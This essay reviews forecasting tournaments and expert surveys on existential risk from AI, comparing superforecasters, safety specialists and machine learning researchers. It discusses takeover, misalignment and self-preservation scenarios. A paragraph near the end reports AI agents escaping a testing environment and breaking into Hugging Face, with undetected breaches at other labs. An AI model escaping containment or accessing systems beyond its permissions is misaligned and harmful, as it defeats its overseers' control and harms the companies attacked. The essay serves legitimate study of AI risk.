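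Months of argument barely narrowed the gap between superforecasters and experts. The two groups were much closer on near-term technology, with superforecasters expecting an AI to win Olympiad gold in 2035 and experts in 2030. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction and could not absorb them in a couple of months while also considering a dozen other questions. Another critic, who had taken part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning.

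### Eight weeks of debate between concerned and sceptical forecasters

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues designed a follow-up partly to test these complaints and reported it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put extinction through AI below 1% in the tournament. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement recommended the concerned participants. Because the organisers selected people for their disagreement, the gap between the groups is not evidence of how common either view is.

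The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned participants a median of 31. They argued on a forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, in which each person had to summarise the other's position. At the end, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side did, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. This is narrower than the usual definition because it excludes outcomes in which AI takes permanent control but leaves billions of people alive and comfortable, including the milder forms of gradual disempowerment. One concerned participant lowered their forecast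 partway through because they moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover.

The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. These small changes were only partly due to the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three credited the attention that governments and the public had started paying to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

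Many sceptics stressed how hard it would be to kill every human. To see how much this mattered, Rosenberg and colleagues also asked how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 1% among the sceptics and 32% among the concerned group. The sceptics found this much more likely than an existential catastrophe, but the remaining gap shows that the two groups disagreed about far more than whether a few people would survive.

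### Questions that might change minds

The participants and organisers then looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. They collected about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Each participant spent about ten minutes on most questions and about an hour on a few. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

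The best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR (an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. These abilities matter most for the misalignment scenarios, although a system could have them without any tendency to use them.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with a typical pair, whom they call Yael and Blake. Yael, who is concerned, puts existential catastrophe at 22.9%. She would go up to 30.5% if METR found these abilities and down to 19.4% if it didn't. Blake, a sceptic, would stay at about 0.2% either way. They would end up about 30.3 points apart after a yes and 19.2 points apart after a no. Pooling their odds of a yes gives a probability of about 22%, so the gap they should expect is

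0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points,

about one point less than today's 22.7. On the logarithmic measure that Rosenberg and colleagues use, the question removes about 5% of the disagreement. Most of that comes from the likelier answer, no, which would reassure people like Yael. A yes would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic gave a yes only a 1% chance.

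Other questions had very different effects on the two groups. The table gives median estimates of the chance of each event by 2030 and of the chance of existential catastrophe if the event happens.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: estimate if it happens | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: estimate if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
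| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Top superforecasters expect technology that could cause extinction to exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction through AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |

Answers to the questions about alignment would change only the concerned group's estimates. The sceptics cared more about lethal technology, which is as relevant to misuse as to misaligned AI because either would need some means of killing everyone. For each group, the most informative question by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Alignment researchers probably won't halve their estimates, and that result would probably widen the gap by worrying the concerned group more without changing most sceptics'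 views. Some popular topics had no effect on the median person in either group, including whether US economic growth would average 4% and whether the government would require testing of AI systems.

A 5% reduction looks small partly because the sceptics' low starting point limits how far they can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, see more than a 10% chance of learning something that raises their estimate above 1%. Several questions together might also explain more than one does, but Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask for forecasts about combinations.

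A more serious problem is that people may not know how they would react. Concerned participants were asked what their estimate would be after two AI incidents with large and growing death tolls. Their median answer was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent an hour, which was lower than their starting estimate. One of them answered 90% and another 6%. Concerned participants also often said that new AI policies would hardly change their estimates, yet some lowered theirs during the project because politicians had begun to take an interest.

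### Which extinction, and when

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers added a survey on specific long-term outcomes. It comes closer than the tournament to asking which scenario people expect, because it divides extinction through AI by its cause. The medians for 2100 were:

| Cause of extinction | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes it intentionally | 12% | 0.02% | 600 |
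| AI causes it unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |
| Humans use AI to cause it intentionally | 0.5% | 0.03% | about 17 |

The first row is the clearest case of misalignment. The second includes misaligned systems that destroy humanity as a side effect, but might also include plain malfunctions. The third is misuse. The groups therefore disagreed more about what AI systems would do than about what people would do with them.

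If each column were one person's answers, the sceptic would think extinction through misuse much less likely than the concerned person does. But a survey like the one in 2021 would make the sceptic look more worried about misuse, because it would show only that the sceptic attributes 50% of the extinction risk to misuse and the concerned person about 3%. The sceptic's share is higher because the sceptic thinks extinction through misaligned AI is less likely still.

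The groups were closer on harms short of extinction. The sceptics gave a median probability of 4% to a large drop in human well-being by 2100 because of misuse, and the concerned group gave 2%. The survey also covered a cluster of bad outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the population, and average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| When a bad outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
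|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in that time | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies a total of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics (the sceptics' column sums to more than 100% because each figure is a separate median). Much of the dispute is therefore about timing. Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics argued that some tasks would continue to need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems.

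Judging by each group's median forecast for extinction, almost all of the sceptics' 7.6% for this century consists of outcomes that humanity survives, whereas a large part of the concerned group's 35% is extinction.

### The ninth wave of LEAP

In its current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the institute asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the American public new questions about once a month over three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

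The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) presents the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Participants estimated the probability that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Superforecasters thus rated this event slightly more likely than experts did, in contrast to their answers on extinction. The likely sources that forecasters named most often were errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

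Assuming that such an event would happen, experts and superforecasters put the chance of it coming by 2035 at 50%. Since the experts gave a 62% chance that it would happen, this implies about a 31% chance by 2035. By comparison, the Delphi experts' 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone by 2030 looks high. This may be because they were dividing points among five levels of harm. However, their figure is a mean and may include losses spread over many incidents.

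The panel also forecast a global AI catastrophe, again meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, under two assumptions about technology. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
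|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If these were the only two possibilities and rapid progress had a 25% chance, the estimated risk by 2100 would be 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. With a 75% chance of rapid progress, it would be 8%. Two people can therefore disagree about the overall risk even if they accept the same figures, because they expect AI to advance at different speeds. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before one killed a tenth of humanity.

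Under rapid AI progress, the median expert attributed 67% of the century's total catastrophic risk to AI, compared with about 30% under slow progress. Some forecasters thought AI would become so involved in everything that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. On that view, a war between nuclear powers might count as an AI catastrophe, so the 67% partly reflects how people assign causes.

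None of the main questions isolates misalignment:

| Event | Median expert | Closest scenario |
|---|---|---|
| AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, by end of 2050 | 62% | Malfunction, misuse, war or misalignment |
| Over 10% of humanity dies because of AI, by 2100 | 2% (slow), 10% (rapid) | Any of these |
| Two of the eight largest democracies become authoritarian, by 2040 | about 25% (rapid) | Political harm |
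| Annual cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion (slow), $70 billion (rapid) | Misuse |
| US, UK or EU restricts an AI system's initial release on safety grounds, by 2030 | 50% | None (a policy response) |

The question about democracies comes closest to the power centralisation that worried the Delphi experts. Without assuming anything about AI progress, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay at about two, China and Russia. A rise in that number could be reversed, so it isn't necessarily an existential catastrophe.

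The last row shows that an exact definition can settle a question clearly but leave out relevant events. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count as restricting a release because Anthropic had already released both models. Someone who wanted to know whether governments would step in at all might find the resulting answer misleading.

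### How the forecasts have fared

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. AI progress surprised both superforecasters and experts, but superforecasters more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three about tests of language models, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

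One common scoring rule squares the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. For the Olympiad, experts would get (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84, which is better than the superforecasters' (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95, though both scores are poor.

Over all 38 questions, however, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts also expected more progress in climate technology, where their forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups clearly beat members of the public, but individual forecasters in both groups did not beat either of two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended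 existing trends. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, which supports using medians on questions of this kind.

Participants' short-term accuracy did not correlate with their views on long-term risk, though the tournament's organisers had hoped it would show whose views to trust. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of existential risk than the rest, so neither camp can claim that the better forecasters agree with it. The next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

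LEAP's early results again point to experts underestimating AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* said that recent test results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a newer example. The panel predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, measuring length by the time a human expert needs. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so more than four fifths of the expected increase had arrived with over seven months to go.

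In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked panellists how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 stands for a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups halved in nine months without any organised debate. An earlier eight-week debate about extinction had narrowed disagreement much less, though the questions were too different for a direct comparison.

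Forecasters who have underestimated the speed of AI progress should perhaps raise their estimates of the danger, since the LEAP experts' estimates imply that a catastrophe by 2050 or 2100 is about five times as likely if progress is rapid. This wouldn't necessarily bring sceptics close to the concerned group, because the sceptics in the 2023 debate already expected very capable AI by 2100 and doubted that it would kill everyone. Faster progress does weaken one of their arguments, that 2100 is too soon for such a system to have become dangerous.

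LEAP lets its own panel settle questions that have no obvious test. For example, it asks for the chance that more than half of the panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. This makes a vague event scorable, but the forecast is then about the panel's opinion, and readers can easily mistake it for a forecast about AI. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute made such an error when it first reported one of these questions and corrected it after readers complained.

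Scoring doesn't work for forecasts of existential catastrophe. If the catastrophe happens, nobody may be left to compare the forecasts, and if it doesn't, the result will hardly distinguish between them. The tournament's AI experts implied a 97% chance of avoiding extinction through AI by 2100, and the superforecasters 99.62%, so survival would be only 1.03 times as likely on the superforecasters' view. The two camps of 2023 were further apart, putting the risk at 20% and 0.12%, but the ratio would still be only 1.25.

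## Who is asked, and why they disagree

Nobody can score a forecast of existential catastrophe for accuracy, so readers have to judge the estimates partly by who gave them. Surveys of people who work on AI risk produce higher estimates than surveys of AI researchers in general, and even among specialists the estimates depend heavily on which organisations take part.

### Two surveys of people who work on AI risk

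In May 2021, nine months after Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent out their scenario questionnaire, Bensinger, a staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked a similar group about the size of the risk (*“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, 2021). The two questions were how likely it is that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity does too little technical AI safety research, and how likely the same loss is because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended.

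The first question is about what more research could prevent, and the second is about misalignment. Someone who considers research necessary but far from sufficient can therefore give a much lower answer to the first. One such respondent answered 20% to the first and 90% to the second.

Bensinger wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives shared the survey at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Open Philanthropy. The median answer among the 44 respondents was 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and about 40%. The answers he quotes for the second question range from 2% to 96%.

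Answers differed a lot by employer. The mean answer to the second question was 80% among the five respondents who said they worked at MIRI and 21% among those at OpenAI. Without the five MIRI respondents, the overall mean would have been about 35%. In 2017, Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of these organisations would put more than 10% on a claim close to his first question, but of the 19 respondents who fitted that description, 11 (58%) did.

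The other survey, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, dates from February 2026. It gives the answers of 59 people who agreed to publication, all attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. The median answer to "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" was 25%, and the mean was 34%. A quarter of the answers were at or below 14%, a quarter were at or above 50%, and nine people answered 70% or more.

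The Summit survey did not divide this risk among scenarios. Its closest question was whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into various dangers, rated from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). "AI-enabled human takeover", in which people use AI to seize power permanently, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more effort on it. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, almost entirely because of respondents who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) after 2032.

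These scores are not probabilities. One respondent said that all the issues deserved much more support and that their answers reflected which were most neglected. Someone who attributes 60% of the risk to misalignment and 20% to human takeover could still want the next grant to go to human takeover if most of the field already works on misalignment.

Commenters criticised the choice of attendees. One wrote that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of views, given them memos arguing for more attention to human takeovers, and then polled them. The commenter guessed that attendees represented about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organiser accepted that the group was selected but thought the memos had less influence, because attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent and many people probably answered before reading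 them. Another commenter named five groups with distinct outlooks, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine learning researchers. In one attendee's view, about half of these groups were decently represented.

Commenters also found the question about resources ambiguous because it didn't specify whether the total could grow. A respondent could answer "more" to everything if they assumed it could, but otherwise had to take effort away from something.

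### Change over time

Both surveys can be set beside the overall estimates that Clarke, Carlier and Schuett collected as a by-product.

| | August 2020 | May 2021 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Clarke, Carlier and Schuett | Bensinger, second question | Summit |
| Respondents | 75 | 44 | 59 |
| Causes covered | Anything due to AI | AI not doing what deployers intended | Any cause |
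| Deadline | None | None | 2100 |
| Median | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| Mean | 23% | about 40% | 34% |

The medians are weak evidence of whether experts have become more worried (10% to 25%) or slightly less worried (30% to 25%). The first two surveys were only nine months apart and went to several of the same organisations, yet one median was three times the other. The survey with the lower median even covered more kinds of catastrophe, since it included war and misuse. If differences in design and respondents can produce a gap of 20 points in nine months, they could also produce a gap of 5 or 15 points over five years, even if opinions hadn't changed.

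Commenters on Bensinger's post suggested some reasons for the gap. MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in his survey, but only 1 of 43 in the earlier one. Bensinger let people write any number, whereas the earlier survey offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers look normal. Clarke added that a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been may sound more likely than an "existential catastrophe", even though the two phrases were supposed to mean roughly the same thing.

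The 2026 question did not mention AI, and one attendee wrote that most of their probability estimate came from indirect effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapses. The surveys show that specialists still disagreed widely in 2026, but measuring change would require asking the same people the same question again, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel did with its question about AI's impact by 2040.

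All of these surveys predate the disclosures that began in July 2026. That month OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta then found breaches of their own that they had missed. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, compared it with incidents from six months earlier and wrote that it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026).

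No survey fielded since those disclosures appears to have asked experts which catastrophe they expect. Some individuals have given estimates of the overall risk. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, for example, said in September that the chance of AI eliminating all humans within a decade was above 10%. But people who speak up after an alarming event are not a representative sample of the field.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, but people can agree on that policy while fearing different disasters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, released in September 2026, covers 111 national security professionals. The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% of them thought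 the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe had reached the threshold they would set for continuing to pursue US leadership in AI. The project started in October 2025, so some or all of them may have answered before July 2026.

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) did ask about causes, but the respondents were 241 language models from 33 developers. Almost all of them named loss of control over AI as the most likely of four causes. Human specialists have never come close to agreeing this much. The models learned from overlapping collections of human writing in which loss of control is a prominent theme, so their answers are not 241 independent judgments. The same caution applies, to a lesser degree, to human experts who have all read the same few books and blog posts.

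### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked for the beliefs behind people's concern. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and got 111 responses (about 10%). About two thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came through a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the study.

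Field based his statements on objections raised in 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers. Respondents rated each statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The last three columns of the table are group means.

| Statement (shortened) | Share of all who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
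| Some AIs may deserve moral concern | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
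| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Every mean for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, so that column probably covers only seven people. If one of them had answered 5 instead of 1, the group's mean would have risen by 0.57. The gaps on turning AIs off and on overstated risks would remain after such a change, but the gap on self-preservation would not.

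At least 20% of respondents must have agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that technical researchers should be concerned about them, because the two agreement rates, 77% and 43%, add up to 120%. These views are compatible, since a person can think the danger is smaller than the headlines suggest and still want researchers to take it seriously.

Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who expected AI to remain a tool without goals also tended to think that humans could always turn it off and that the risks were overstated. He calls this the "controllable tool" view. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, AI systems develop drives of their own, and researchers should worry about catastrophe. People who wanted AGI soon were more likely to hold the "controllable tool" view.

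These are clusters of beliefs, and they don't prove that the respondents fall into two camps. The same correlations would appear if people were spread evenly along a line from unconcerned to very concerned. Field's standard deviations, which are between 1.03 and 1.32, can't show whether there are two camps either. If half of the respondents answered 2 and half answered 4, the standard deviation would be 1. If 40% answered 3, 20% each answered 2 and 4, and 10% each answered 1 and 5, it would be about 1.1, although most people would be in the middle or next to it.

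He also didn't ask respondents which catastrophe they thought was most likely, but their responses to an open question about misconceptions show how the two views might affect their answer. One respondent thought the top misconception was that catastrophic risk comes from rogue AI rather than from slow harms to society. Another named the belief that people can simply turn off a badly behaved AI.

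### Whether unfamiliarity explains low concern

Field asked respondents how well they knew certain AI safety terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that capable systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals. For example, an AI trying to cure a disease and an AI trying to maximise a company's profits would both do better if they kept running, so both would have a reason to resist being switched off.

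Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) People who knew the safety terms tended to be more concerned. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans), 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from rejecting its premises.

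The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. People who knew the term were also somewhat less likely to expect AI to remain a tool (29% versus 41%), but only around 20 people knew it, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

The safety researchers may have produced most of the correlation on their own. They gave "overstated" about 1.7 points less than everybody else, and its standard deviation was 1.19. Suppose they also scored 2.5 points higher on the five-step familiarity scale, that familiarity had a standard deviation of 1.3, and that the two were unrelated among all other respondents. With safety researchers making up 9% of the sample, the correlation would be about

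−(0.09 × 0.91 × 1.7 × 2.5) / (1.19 × 1.3) ≈ −0.22.

Under these assumptions, the published correlation could arise simply because safety researchers know their own field's terms and worry about its subject. Calculating the correlation among academics alone would show whether anything else contributes to it.

Concern may also lead to familiarity, since someone who is worried about AI has a reason to read about AI safety, take a job in it and learn its vocabulary. The audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* was far more worried than AI researchers in general before the talk began, as one would expect if concern draws people to the material. The two accounts differ on what should happen when people read something they would not have chosen themselves. If unfamiliarity causes low concern, reading should raise concern.

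Field's survey included such a test. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, including an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly overall, but not by enough to rule out chance, and strongly contrasting texts got similar reactions. This is weak evidence against his explanation. The reading took less than five minutes, and the 87 people who continued past it were divided among the four texts, so only a large effect would have been detectable.

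Longer exposure to the arguments has not produced agreement either. The sceptical forecasters barely raised their estimates during their long debate with concerned ones, so knowing the arguments is not enough to make everyone worry. But these forecasters were chosen for their scepticism, and ordinary machine learning researchers might react differently. In Field's survey, 51% of respondents expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge, so people may also hold the relevant belief without knowing the term for it. A better test would randomly offer some researchers a full course on AI safety and ask everyone the same questions before the course and a year later.

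### Five explanations of disagreement over scenarios

Field studied how concerned people are, while the 2021 survey found that specialists also disagree about which catastrophe to expect. At least five things could cause that disagreement, and they would produce different patterns in the data.

Respondents may understand the question differently. If so, clarifying the wording should change people's answers, and sharing a definition should bring those answers closer together. One of Bensinger's respondents answered 50% to his second question but would have said about 15% on a narrower reading, and another moved from 56% to 38%. At the Summit, one person counted disempowerment only if "reflected human preferences" no longer had a major influence on the future. Two people could both see a 10% chance of extinction and a 30% chance that AI systems take over but preserve human values. One may answer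 10% and the other 40% because only the second person counts the takeover.

Asking respondents to match a dozen short stories to the scenarios would show whether they define the scenarios differently. People who sort the stories identically but still give different probabilities disagree about how likely the scenarios are. Much of the disagreement about overall risk is probably of this kind, since the concerned and sceptical forecasters remained far apart after discussing definitions at length.

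Experts may also disagree because of deeper beliefs about AI, especially about whether it will act like an agent and how fast it will progress. Someone who expects AI to remain a tool would probably attribute most of the risk to war and misuse, while someone who expects it to develop its own goals would probably favour the takeover scenarios. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing* found a related split. In that survey, 46% expected only a few actors to be able to develop frontier AI in 2035, while 54% expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to. The council traces this to a dispute about whether progress will keep depending on ever more expensive computing. The first group has more reason to fear concentrated power, and the second has more reason to fear misuse by small groups.

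Among specialists, the evidence for such an effect is weaker. Those at the Summit who expected AGI sooner gave somewhat higher estimates of the overall risk, but the correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation. The 2021 survey found only weak correlations between scenarios, and two firmly opposed worldviews would probably have produced stronger ones. A good test would be to have respondents assume slow progress and then rapid progress. If two people who disagree about takeover give similar answers under each assumption, their disagreement is about the speed of progress, and if their answers still differ, it has another source.

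Another possibility is that nobody has analysed most of the scenarios thoroughly. If so, people should disagree least about the best-studied scenario and converge on the others as more work appears. The 2021 survey offers mixed evidence. Its best-studied scenario, takeover by a single system, had the smallest interquartile range (15 points), but its mean absolute deviation (13 points) was around the middle of the range across scenarios. Disagreement among Carlsmith's reviewers is harder to explain this way, because they had all read the same long report on one route to catastrophe and their overall estimates still ranged from 0.00002% to over 77%. Researchers have now studied gradual disempowerment in some detail, so asking about it every few years would show whether more analysis brings estimates closer together.

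Unlike the other explanations, the selection of respondents mainly affects the averages, because each organisation or network has its own outlook. If selection matters a great deal, gaps between groups should be large and differences within them small, and the results should change with the invitation list. The difference between MIRI and OpenAI in Bensinger's survey fits this pattern. So does the contrast between the specialists and the much broader sample surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues, where only about 3% of answers to an open question were about existential risk. But the Summit answers ranged from 5% to 95%, even though critics thought the attendees were too alike. Sending one questionnaire to random samples from several organisations would show how much of the variation comes from differences between them. For views on scenarios, the best available clue is the small gap between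 technical and policy researchers in 2021, which suggests that the type of work matters little.

Some answers may be little more than guesses. If so, the same person would give noticeably different numbers a few weeks apart, and irrelevant details such as the order of the options would change the answers. Many of Bensinger's respondents volunteered that their probabilities were uncertain or unstable, and specialists in the 2021 survey reported low confidence. Researchers could measure this by asking everyone twice. If answers for war had a standard deviation of 20 points across people, and one person's repeated answers typically varied by 10 points around their average, this kind of guesswork would account for (10/20)², or a quarter, of the variance.

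Experts may give scattered and hesitant answers because the question is too hard to do more than guess, or because they haven't analysed it enough. Having people study a scenario for a few days can show which explanation is right. If they lacked analysis, their answers should become steadier and closer together. If the question is simply too hard, their answers may become steadier without getting closer, or may not improve at all. The difference matters for Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's main recommendation, which was to analyse the neglected scenarios in more detail.

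### Using the answers to set priorities

In the comments on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Maxime Riché matched each scenario with a field of work that could make it less likely, such as alignment or cooperation, then compared the fields by the probabilities of their scenarios. He estimated that cooperation was about half as important as the hard version of alignment, and that an easier, partial version of alignment was as important as the hard one. The results stayed similar when he let some scenarios happen before others. He asked whether the survey therefore showed that technical alignment, AI governance, cooperation and limiting misuse were all within a factor of ten of each other in importance.

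This modest claim holds up well for the averages. Misalignment received about 50% of the total and war at least 15%, a ratio of roughly three, and splitting or merging options would be unlikely to raise that to ten. The claim may not hold for individual experts. A respondent who gave one scenario 70% had at most 30% left for the other five options, or 6% each on average, so this person considered the favourite more than ten times as likely as a typical alternative.

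Replying to Clarke, Riché thought that the misalignment scenarios probably overlapped little with war and misuse. He conceded that a more precise model would help with Clarke's other objection, that a field of work does not match a single scenario.

That point could change the result more than any correction to the survey's numbers. Suppose an alignment programme would remove a tenth of the misalignment risk, or 5 points of the total, and a cooperation programme would remove a tenth of the risk from war, or 1.5 points. Alignment then looks more than three times as important. But Clarke expected some kinds of cooperation to reduce misalignment as well, for instance if rival developers agreed not to rush. If the cooperation programme also removed a tenth of the misalignment risk, it would remove 6.5 points and rank above alignment, even with the same estimates for every scenario.

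Riché's argument that uncertainty favours spreading effort across fields holds if each additional project in a field achieves less than the one before, which is often true once the most promising ideas have funding. Without diminishing returns, a funder who wants the largest expected reduction in risk should put everything into the field that looks best, however uncertain the estimates. Riché also saw the uncertainty as a reason to improve the estimates, which is close to what the survey team had recommended.

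He limited his claim to importance, meaning the size of the problem, and left out how many people already work on it and how easy it is to make progress. Those factors can reverse a ranking. If one more researcher would remove 0.01% of the misalignment risk but 0.05% of the smaller risk from war, the researcher would do more good working on war (0.05% of 15 is more than 0.01% of 50).

Clarke preferred to compare specific plans, and Riché answered that comparing whole fields took much less effort. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett designed the survey to help choose which scenarios to examine first, and the easier comparison may be good enough for that. Anyone dividing up a budget also needs to know what each plan would achieve, which the survey didn't cover.
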